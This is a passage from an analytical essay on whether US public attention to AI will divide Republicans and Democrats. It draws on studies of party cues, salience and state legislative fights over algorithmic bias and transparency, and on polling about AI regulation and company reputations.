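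Atkinson also ran experiments, which are better evidence that coverage does some harm. All participants read about the same Democratic bill to expand school funding and the same Republican objections. Some read that the debate had become a heated partisan brawl, and others that lawmakers were trying to settle their differences. Many who read about a brawl, including Democrats, turned against the bill even when they liked what it would do. John Lovett, interviewed alongside Atkinson, found that coverage brings in more members of Congress with their own demands. In 2017 Republicans agreed on repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, but couldn't agree on how, and the attempt failed.

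In these studies, public attention made bills harder to pass because it disgusted the public and divided the majority party. Both effects can occur without Republicans and Democrats moving apart. An advocate with a precise bill therefore has some reason to avoid publicity, even if the claim that attention divides the two parties is wrong.

It is unclear how much advocates can still achieve by avoiding public attention. NOTUS's *Fewer Debates and Laws, More Nominees* compares hundreds of Senate votes in 2021 and 2022 with those in 2025 and 2026, and reports that the Senate now debates little and spends much of its time on party-line votes over nominees. Delaying public attention helps advocates less if Congress passes few laws in the meantime.

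### Prominent issues on which the parties agreed

Most of the biggest laws pass with support from both parties, which we would not expect if public attention reliably divided the parties. Curry and Lee (2019), in *Non-Party Government*, examined laws that came to recorded votes between 1973 and 2016. On landmark laws, an average of 66% of the minority party's House members voted yes. The share fell below half in only two Congresses, those of 1993–94 and 2009–10, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. Later Congresses passed laws on infrastructure, gun violence and same-sex marriage, all well-known subjects, with votes from both parties.

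These figures leave out every bill that failed, and a proposal that splits the parties is more likely to fail, especially in the Senate. Curry and Lee's list of 254 majority-party priorities from 1985 to 2016 gives a rough idea of how many are missing, since the majority got nothing it wanted on 49% of those priorities. The parties can also agree on a law without agreeing on the issue, and they remained far apart on guns after passing a gun law together. Even so, they have often compromised on prominent subjects, which the second step of the argument doesn't allow for.

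In *The Making of Partisan Issues* (2012), Jochim followed 18 issues through Congress from 1975 to 2004 and found that party conflict grew on some, shrank on others and often reversed direction. For the six issues with enough polling, Jochim also measured salience and reputation. Salience was the percentage of Americans who named the issue as the country's most important problem. Reputation was how many points one party led by when pollsters asked which would handle the issue better.

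The effect of attention turned out to depend on reputation. In Jochim's statistical model, each extra percentage point of salience changes the gap between Republican and Democratic voting records by this many points:

0.41 − 0.03 × (the leading party's advantage on the issue)

When neither party has an advantage on an issue, a ten-point increase in salience is associated with a voting gap about four points wider. The association disappears when one party's advantage reaches roughly 14 points, and above that, more attention is associated with less conflict. A party that voters distrust on an issue can fight over it at little risk while few people are paying attention, but has a reason to compromise once the issue could lose it an election.

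Education followed that course. Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 promising to abolish the federal Department of Education, and by 1998 Democrats led by 46% to 26% on which party would handle education better. Education rose from 17th among voters' concerns in the 1984 presidential election to first in 2000. Republicans softened their position after losing the 1996 presidential election, and in 2001 they joined Democrats in passing the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools. By 2002 the Democratic lead on education had fallen to three points.

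Neither party has a large lead on AI yet. In three polls from the autumn of 2026, one party's lead on the issue was between two and nine points. With leads of that size, Jochim's model predicts that attention to AI will divide the parties, but will widen the voting gap by only one to four points for every ten-point rise in salience. (The average voting gap on economics, a reliably partisan subject, was about 55 points.) If voters came to trust one party much more on AI, the model predicts that further attention would push the other party towards that party's position. A clear Democratic lead could then make Republicans more willing to regulate.

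The estimated effect sizes deserve little confidence. The model uses 89 observations that end in 2004, before the parties polarized further. Jochim also reports that, when a quarter of the public names an issue, an eight-point increase in a party's disadvantage cuts the voting gap by nearly 30 points, but the published coefficients imply a cut of about four points. The direction of the effect is more believable, and the education case is consistent with it.

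Jochim, unlike Lee, found no detectable effect of presidential attention, but the two studied different things. Jochim measured how much of each State of the Union address dealt with a broad subject such as crime, while Lee looked at votes on the president's own agenda items. Presidents can praise education in every address without dividing the parties and still split the Senate when they champion a particular bill.

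### An experiment with speeches about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician takes up AI. They registered their plan in advance and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About a quarter of the participants read nothing. The rest each read one short speech by an invented politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

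The registration document, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), gives the wording of the speeches. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised to promote AI and automation, saying they would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. All three ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced".

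Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation and gave their reasons. They also chose whether to sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three speeches. Among people who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows differences from this group in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
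|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The speeches moved opinions in the expected directions, but two of them made people less willing to act. Battiston and colleagues found that the speeches mostly weakened existing beliefs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention among initially pessimistic people, and the pessimistic speech raised worry about jobs mainly among people who were initially optimistic. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no settled view beforehand. Giving undecided people more to consider may make them less willing to sign, though the study can't confirm that this was the reason.

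People who did choose a petition also moved towards the middle. Among them, the optimistic speech raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 3.9 points, and the balanced speech raised it by 6.1 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties looking for a divisive issue have had little to gain from AI.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than its result. The pessimistic speech, the closest of the three to what a campaign against AI companies would say, didn't reduce willingness to sign. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did so on the website, where the researchers couldn't tell which speech each signer had read. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

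The experiment's invented politician had no party, and this is the feature that matters most for the inevitability argument. Hearing about AI from a politician didn't push people toward opposing views, and the effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology, so the content of the debate doesn't seem to divide people by itself. The argument's third step concerns a case the experiment didn't test, in which a Democrat gives one speech and a Republican gives the other.

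### Countries with more than two parties

If two-party competition causes the split, AI should divide voters less where several parties compete. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in how the speeches affected Americans, Germans and Italians, although Germany and Italy both have several sizeable parties. But the experiment used no party labels, so it could hardly have detected an effect of party competition.

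A later survey by the pollster Mandate covered nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. The magazine Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers.

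Britain doesn't fit the two-party explanation well. Several parties win seats in its parliament, yet British progressives resemble American progressives more than Spanish ones on AI. Other differences between the countries fit this pattern at least as well as the number of parties does. About 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, and the share in European countries was a third to a half as large. Only 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. British and American media also give AI far more attention, and complaints about AI spread easily between the two countries because they share a language.

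In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. That fits the first half of the inevitability argument, that people take sides only after an issue gets their attention. It doesn't show whether continental voters will divide by party when they take sides. A multiparty system can still split, because its parties can form two hostile blocs. The two-party system may well deepen American divisions, but the evidence on AI doesn't show that it causes them.

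### From a split to powerless advocates

A partisan split over AI by 2028 wouldn't show that advocates had made no difference. People who argue that public attention will inevitably divide the parties also advise delaying that attention, which would be pointless if nobody could affect its timing. Their argument also doesn't establish which side each party would take or how deep the split would be.

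The argument is stronger on whether the parties will split at all. Advocates have little control over what a president says about AI, or over whether a recession arrives while voters are worried about their jobs. Lee's research suggests that a president taking a position is enough to make party-line votes more common, and by September 2026 Trump had taken a position on slowing AI down. Some division in Congress over that question is therefore likely. A general split over AI is much less certain, because the parties have often ended up agreeing on prominent issues when one side's position was losing it votes, and most Republican voters in 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those voters could restrain their party's leaders, or they could come to agree with them.

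## How voters take their positions from party leaders

Whether Republican voters come to agree with their leaders about AI depends first on how many of them hear what the leaders say. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that on most issues, most people have a loose collection of "considerations" rather than a settled opinion. These are reasons for leaning one way or the other, and they reach people mainly from politicians, experts and journalists. People answer poll questions using whichever considerations come to mind, which would explain why many Americans gave noticeably different answers about data centres after only four months.

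### Receiving and accepting a message

In Zaller's model, a message changes someone's opinion in two steps. The person must receive it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and must then accept it. The chance of a change is the product of the two:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

People who follow politics closely hear more political messages than inattentive people do. They are also often harder to persuade, because they are better at noticing when a message comes from the other side or conflicts with their values.

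Suppose attentive voters have an 80% chance of receiving any message about AI and inattentive voters have a 20% chance. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Leaders of both parties say the government should test powerful AI models before release. Nobody has a partisan reason to object, so 70% of those who receive the message accept it. In both parties, the message persuades 56% of attentive voters (0.8 × 0.7) and 14% of inattentive ones (0.2 × 0.7).

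Now suppose Democratic leaders support testing and Republican leaders oppose it. Voters still accept 70% of the messages they receive from their own party. Attentive voters accept only 10% of those they receive from the other party, but inattentive voters accept 40%, because they often don't realise who is speaking.

| Voters | Persuaded by own party | Persuaded by other party | Net movement towards own party |
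|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 48 points |
| Inattentive | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 6 points |

When party leaders disagree, attentive Democrats move 48 points towards testing and attentive Republicans move 48 points away from it, which puts them 96 points apart. Inattentive Democrats and Republicans end up only 12 points apart. Attentive voters in both parties had moved together when their leaders agreed.

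Zaller's main historical case was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders backed the war, support for it was highest among the most attentive Americans, liberals included. By 1970 leaders had divided, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives mostly had not. In a 2009 experiment by Adam Berinsky, switching both parties from united opposition to united support raised public support by between 12% and 22%, according to John Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011).

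### Experiments with party labels

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave each of 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version gave a family with one child nearly $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other gave $250 a month and partial insurance, and cut families off for life after 18 months. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. In half the reports, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and in the other half those figures were reversed.

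On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. Once participants knew the parties' positions, whether the plan suited their ideology had no detectable effect on support in either group. But participants didn't think they had followed their party. When Cohen asked what had shaped their views, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and the influence of a typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at 3.25.

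A later study in the same paper suggests how this happens. A party's endorsement changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought were at stake. For example, a Republican might picture AI testing as a defence against terrorists if their own party supported it, but as officials censoring software if Democrats proposed it.

Cohen's students were few and unusually partisan, and the reports they read quoted politicians giving reasons, so they saw arguments along with the party cue. Unexpectedly, participants of both ideologies preferred plans that went against their backers' reputation, a result relevant to anyone looking for a bill's sponsor. With Republican support, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70.

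*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) tested whether the distance between the parties' positions affects how people form opinions. Participants read strong or weak arguments for and against oil and gas drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Some participants learned nothing about the parties' positions, some read that the parties were fairly close together, and some read that they were far apart. People who read that the parties were close generally sided with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in their opinions. If this applies to AI, a good argument from safety advocates will persuade more people before the parties take opposite sides than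 afterwards.

A party label also signals ideology, so a conservative who supports a Republican plan may be assuming that it's conservative. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, separated loyalty from ideology by using Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. These included abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology*). Before saying whether they supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour, some people read that Trump supported it and others read that he took the conservative side. A control group answered without any mention of him.

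Republicans moved towards whichever position Trump had supposedly taken. Those most likely to follow him to the left included strong Republicans and self-described conservatives. A later paper, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, notes that Barber and Pope also found a weaker effect of Barack Obama's cues on Democrats.

Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow Trump. This is compatible with Zaller's view that inattentive voters hardly change their opinions, because an experiment shows the cue to everybody. Nearly all participants receive it and differ only in whether they accept it. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much one statement by a president changes inattentive people's opinions, though they may understate the effect of a position that a president repeats for months.

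### When the policy still matters

In experiments published in 2011, Bullock gave people long, newspaper-style articles about changes to health coverage for the poor. The policy details affected their opinions at least as much as party cues did. Cohen's participants also had details but ignored them, so such information doesn't always influence opinions. But Cohen selected students who were strong partisans, while Bullock's readers were more varied.

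Voters also follow their party less when they can easily see what a policy means for their values. In an experiment described in an LSE article (2019), Democrats would take either side on whether to tax sales or income, depending on what their party said. They became less willing to follow the party after reading that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. The researchers also found that party cues had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was obvious. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

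Most AI policy is more like the choice between sales and income taxes than like abortion. Few voters could say what a third-party audit of an AI model involves, or who gains from preemption. That gives party leaders a lot of room to define these proposals, but voters who learn more about them could become less dependent on their leaders.

The most encouraging result for people who rely on argument comes from a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, which tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 American partisans. Some participants read a message, some learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view, and some got both. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did. But the messages worked about equally well whether or not people learned that their leader disagreed, as if they had added the two influences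 together.

For example, suppose an argument for AI testing raises Republican support by four points and Trump's opposition lowers it by eight. Among Republicans who encounter both, support falls by four points instead of eight. The argument helped, but it looks like a failure because support still fell.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's result seems to conflict with Druckman and colleagues' finding that arguments lose their force when the parties are far apart. Tappin and colleagues covered many more issues, so their result is better evidence on whether one leader's opposition cancels an argument's effect. But they didn't vary how far apart participants thought the parties were, so people might still stop listening to arguments once positions on an issue become a mark of party membership.

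### The reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The most striking sign of a partisan shift on AI is in people's views of companies rather than policies. Each year the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris rank the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. In 2024, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) gives an average partisan gap of 2.3 points for the ten highest-rated companies, though a company is unlikely to reach the top ten unless supporters of both parties like it.

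Trump embraced the AI industry in that period, so OpenAI's scores are what one would expect if voters were following cues. Anthropic's are harder to interpret. It had a one-point gap in 2026, but Axios gives no 2024 figure to show whether the gap was already that small. The company had angered the administration by refusing to let the government use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Washington Times noted that Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

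Those attacks could have influenced Republicans even though Harris found only a small gap between the parties' ratings of Anthropic, rather than a large Democratic lead. Harris collected its ratings between 13 February and 3 March, and the order came only at the end of February, so most people had probably answered before it. Also, if Republicans had warmed to AI companies in general, Anthropic's conflict with a Republican White House might have kept its ratings among them from rising too, leaving it with similar ratings from both parties.

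About 325 people rated each company, which leaves perhaps 120 Republicans and 120 Democrats. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (Harris doesn't say, so this is a guess), the margin of error on a partisan gap is:

1.96 × 20 × √(1/120 + 1/120) ≈ 5 points

The margin of error on a change between two years is about seven points, so the 11-point widening of OpenAI's partisan gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic's true gap could be anywhere from about four points in the Democrats' favour to six in the Republicans'.

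Harris also changed its formula in 2026, dropping scores for innovation, growth, values and good causes and adding one for relevance. The change moved companies' overall scores by an average of 0.1 points, but it could have affected the partisan gap more. That gap also widened for Meta, TikTok, Nvidia and X, which suggests that some of the widening for OpenAI reflects feelings about large technology companies in general. People can also admire a company's prospects while wanting the government to regulate it.

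### Republicans who want more regulation than the White House

Three surveys suggest that Republican voters did not simply copy Trump's position on AI regulation in early 2026. After Congress had twice declined to pass preemption, Trump signed an order asking for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The surveys found that Republican voters wanted more regulation than that, though two of the sponsors were campaigning for the policies that respondents favoured.

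The Institute for Family Studies, which has repeatedly warned against preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 people, concentrating on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report that about 80% of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, with strong support among people aligned with either party. They also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one Democratic or Republican congressional candidate who took one of three positions on AI, then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

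In an experiment by Toscano and Stone, Republican-aligned voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported preemption. Republican candidates in other states faced no such reaction. Toscano and Stone advise caution about people's reports of how they would vote. Respondents also learned the candidate's position without hearing Trump's, so the experiment can't show whether voters would reject preemption after learning that he wanted it.

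In a Politico poll published in May, only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. Supporters of Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement were closer to his position than his other voters were. They split evenly, 42% to 42%, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, while 54% of Trump voters outside the movement put safety first. Attachment to Trump may have made MAGA supporters more receptive to his message, or people who already shared his priorities may have been more likely to join the movement.

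Americans for Responsible Innovation had the most direct stake in the results. It commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 750 Republican voters, and released the results the same week it wrote to the White House recommending compulsory tests for the most advanced models. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards at all.

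Some of the other questions were less balanced. One offered two kinds of compulsory government review or "neither", and only 9% chose "neither". Another asked respondents to choose between a promise by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to keep things safe and a remark by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, that the private sector should be allowed to "cook". Respondents preferred Bessent's promise by 71% to 12%, but few people object to safety in the abstract.

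Several questions also mentioned Trump. The White House was by then considering tests of advanced models, and 77% supported the plan after reading that Trump was considering it. Rocco, in the group's press release *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, presents this as voters agreeing with the president. The survey can't show whether Trump's name increased support, because no comparison group read the question without it. A separate question about compulsory outside audits, which didn't mention him, got 85% support. In a later poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI rules, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

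All three surveys of Republican voters found that most wanted some federal rules, though each survey was flawed in a different way. The surveys don't show whether those voters would resist a clear instruction from their party, because the party hadn't given one. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump on preemption, Republican legislators in Utah had sponsored an AI safety bill that the White House fought, and Sacks and Bessent spoke differently about oversight. Zaller's model predicts that when a party's leaders contradict one another, its attentive voters will divide too, and many others will keep their existing views.

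### Why timing isn't enough

The partisan gap in views of OpenAI grew after the White House changed hands. Voters may have been following their party leaders, but at least three other explanations fit the same dates.

Republicans may have become more comfortable with AI because their party was in power, regardless of what its leaders said about the technology. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. The data now run to May 2026 and cover 8,551 people. Average Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and before the new administration had made any AI policy. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party controls the government,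 and presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

People may also form views of AI from values they already hold. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada, as summarised in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). They sorted respondents into four groups based on how each person expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. These beliefs tended to correlate with party preferences, and they predicted whether people wanted to protect existing jobs or help workers adapt. Someone who distrusts employers could reach a typically Democratic view of AI without hearing a Democrat talk about AI.

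Politicians may instead be following voters. If the White House took up model testing in May 2026 partly because its supporters wanted it, a later poll showing that Republicans agree with Trump would not be good evidence that they took their position from him.

Pollsters can narrow down these explanations by asking people how closely they follow politics. If voters are following cues from party leaders, the partisan gap should widen mainly among people who pay attention to politics, as in the worked example. If Republicans are reacting to their party being in power, inattentive partisans should change their views too, since nearly everyone knows who the president is.

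Politicians' names may affect voters' views on AI policy. In a July 2024 poll reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to favour repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, but only 5% of Biden voters and 3% of Trump voters wanted to eliminate AI regulation entirely. Biden's name may account for much of the difference between these results, but repealing one order is also a much smaller step than abolishing all regulation.

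### The experiment nobody seems to have published

To test this directly, researchers would tell some randomly chosen Republicans that Trump supports a particular AI rule, tell others that he opposes it, tell a third group nothing, and compare the groups' views of the rule. They would do the same with Democrats, using Democratic leaders. No published study appears to have done this for AI policy, although several have come close.

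The politician in Battiston and colleagues' speeches had no party. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that varied both who delivered a message and whether it was about racial bias, automation or the social effects of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly varied whether Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, then asked people about regulation and a halt to AI development. This tests whether people excuse their own party's misuse of AI, not whether they adopt its policy. A newer experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, is registered and scheduled to run from August to November 2026. It asks people to think about their economic or other identities before dividing $100 among four organisations.

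Partisan messages can change how people respond to an AI system. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and people who read it argued back more. So a party can make its supporters less willing to learn from a chatbot by attacking it as hostile.

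Researchers could run the missing experiment without deceiving anyone. Barber and Pope's method requires a leader who has spoken on both sides of an issue, and Trump has come close to doing so on AI. In May 2026, he said on Fox News that advanced AI needed some safeguards, and in September he argued against slowing AI down.

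## How AI policy gets drawn into older party disputes

Legislators can divide by party over an AI bill without any cue from their leaders if the bill resembles something the parties already fight about. A legislator who has never thought about algorithms may see a rule on how insurers use them as just another rule on insurers. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for this effect in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had an established position on AI. They surveyed legislators across the country and followed bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings, debates and votes.

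### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers", features of a bill that can set off a partisan reaction: how it defines the problem, the policy tool it uses, the stakeholders who take part and the policy subsystem that handles it.

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to regulate software that screens job applicants. The bill's sponsors could define the problem as secrecy, because applicants don't know that software is judging them, or as racial bias, because the software rejects too many black applicants. The parties have argued about race and hiring for decades, but not about secret software. The bill could require a notice to applicants or a licence from a new state agency, and a Republican who accepts the notice may well reject the agency. Neither party has much reason to distrust computer scientists who testify, but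 legislators will recognise a familiar dispute if civil rights groups testify on one side and the chamber of commerce on the other. The legislature could also treat the bill as labour law, civil rights law or data privacy, and each of these fields has its own lobbyists and history of party conflict.

"Subsystem shopping" means placing a new issue in the policy area where it has the best chance of success. Political scientists already used "venue shopping" to mean choosing an institution, as when campaigners who expect to lose in Congress go to court instead. Subsystem shopping can happen within a single legislature, which may treat a facial recognition bill differently if it covers schools as well as police. The tactic suits issues like AI that involve many policy areas and don't yet belong to any of them.

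### What state legislators thought in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. The parties agreed on general questions. Of all respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. Most respondents in both parties (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy enough to address.

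Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed about what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred that governments monitor AI and offer incentives "but not formally regulate" it, so some legislators who wanted to "start regulating" evidently didn't have binding rules in mind. Republican support for building the government's own AI expertise was also about 31 points lower.

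The partisan gap varied widely between uses of AI.

| Share saying risks outweigh benefits | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Predicting where crime will occur | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Automating labour | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Recommending products, news and posts | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

Policing and defence divided the parties long before AI, so the two largest gaps are what the theory predicts. But the wording of the policing question may have widened its gap. The question included the view of civil rights groups and some researchers that the software increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods without reducing crime. Legislators were therefore reacting to the racial framing and to familiar stakeholders as well as to the technology.

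The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Treating it as random, and assuming that everyone answered, the margin of error on the gap over formal regulation is:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/43 + 0.38 × 0.62/84) ≈ 17 points

The true gap could then be anywhere between about 12 and 46 points. The gaps on weapons and policing are also too large to be due to chance. The evidence of agreement between the parties is much weaker, because a survey this small would miss many real differences. For example, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported privacy legislation, but the true gap could be zero or as large as 26 points. Legislators who answer an unsolicited survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

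*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the parties agreed on regulation in general. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys it draws on, Republican officials were less supportive of auditing hiring software for bias (estimated effect −0.39) and of regulating AI in parole and sentencing (−0.40), but they were also less supportive of AI regulation in general, by about as much (−0.36). If the mention of bias were the main reason for Republicans' lower support, the gap on general regulation should have been smaller.

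### Idaho drops bias for transparency

Courts often use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, based on factors such as age at first arrest. In February 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to restrict these tools. He presented it as a remedy for racial bias and told Public News Service that some of the programs overstated the risk posed by African-Americans (*Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials*, 2019). A Democratic senator supported him. The original bill barred courts from using a tool until the Idaho Supreme Court had validated it as "free of bias". Chaney wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that it would also have ended trade-secret protection for the companies that owned the tools.

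In committee, one representative denied that the tools were biased. A spokesman for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers objected that the existing bail system was itself unfair, and that the bill would delay software that might replace it. Chaney told MuckRock, for *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*, that the members also got "bogged down" in how anyone would prove the absence of bias. He and his main ally, Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, then stopped pressing the point about race and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the tools worked. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Jacobson and colleagues report that this interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it shifted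 the subject from criminal justice to the government's use of AI in general.

The bill only narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then moved an amendment that replaced its text with a new section beginning "All pretrial risk assessment tools shall be transparent" (Idaho Legislature, *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118*, 2019). Both chambers passed the new version unanimously, with 66 votes in the House, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2019). According to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the privacy group EPIC, the law makes public all the data used to build or validate a tool, bars trade secrecy as a defence and lets defendants review the calculations behind their scores.

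Groups with different politics could support the bill for their own reasons. The ACLU of Idaho, in *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019), backed it as a restriction on racially biased software but wanted it to be stronger. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated it favourably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, because it would make government more transparent. Clayton's coalition also had a commercial interest, since it represents companies that insure bail bonds and lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Jacobson and colleagues call such companies a "disrupted industry", and point out that Republicans who listen to business may favour regulating AI when it threatens an established business in their state.

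The issue of bias was an obstacle in Idaho, but only partly for partisan reasons. A Republican had raised it, defence lawyers were among those who resisted the proposed test for bias, and some of the resistance was about whether the test could work. The test was dropped, so although the law lets outsiders check a tool for bias, courts can keep using one that fails.

### Illinois asks employers about race

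Also in 2019, Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring. Employers who used AI to analyse videos of job interviews had to tell applicants and get their consent. The bill had almost no organised opposition, and representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered support for it. During the House debate, a Republican, C.D. Davidsmeyer, checked that the bill only required employers to inform people, and called it a good "personal protection bill". The bill passed with votes from both parties.

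Two years later, an amendment covered employers who relied on AI alone to decide which applicants got an in-person interview. They would have to report the race and ethnicity of the people who applied, were interviewed and were hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Other Republicans thought it was an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a small bloc of them voted against it in each chamber.

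The amendment targeted bias instead of secrecy and required reporting instead of notice, so the votes can't show which change its opponents objected to. The national argument over race had also grown fiercer between the two bills, after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020.

### Colorado regulates insurers, then the police

Colorado's Democratic majority passed a law in 2021 against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, but without enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Legislators argued about whether racial discrimination in insurance was a serious problem and whether regulation or the market would deal with it better,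 and the vote followed party lines.

In 2022, the same legislature considered a bill to pause purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools, set interim rules for its use and create a working group to propose permanent ones. The bill was a stronger intervention than the insurance law, but some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the earlier law.

Academics were the largest group of witnesses, and all six supported the restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. The police, who would use the technology, did not all side with the companies selling it. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs wanted a pause until rules were in place, while the head of a police information-sharing body defended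 the technology. Racial discrimination was one of several concerns raised. Jacobson and colleagues also think including schools kept the debate from becoming one about crime.

### Rules for government and rules for business

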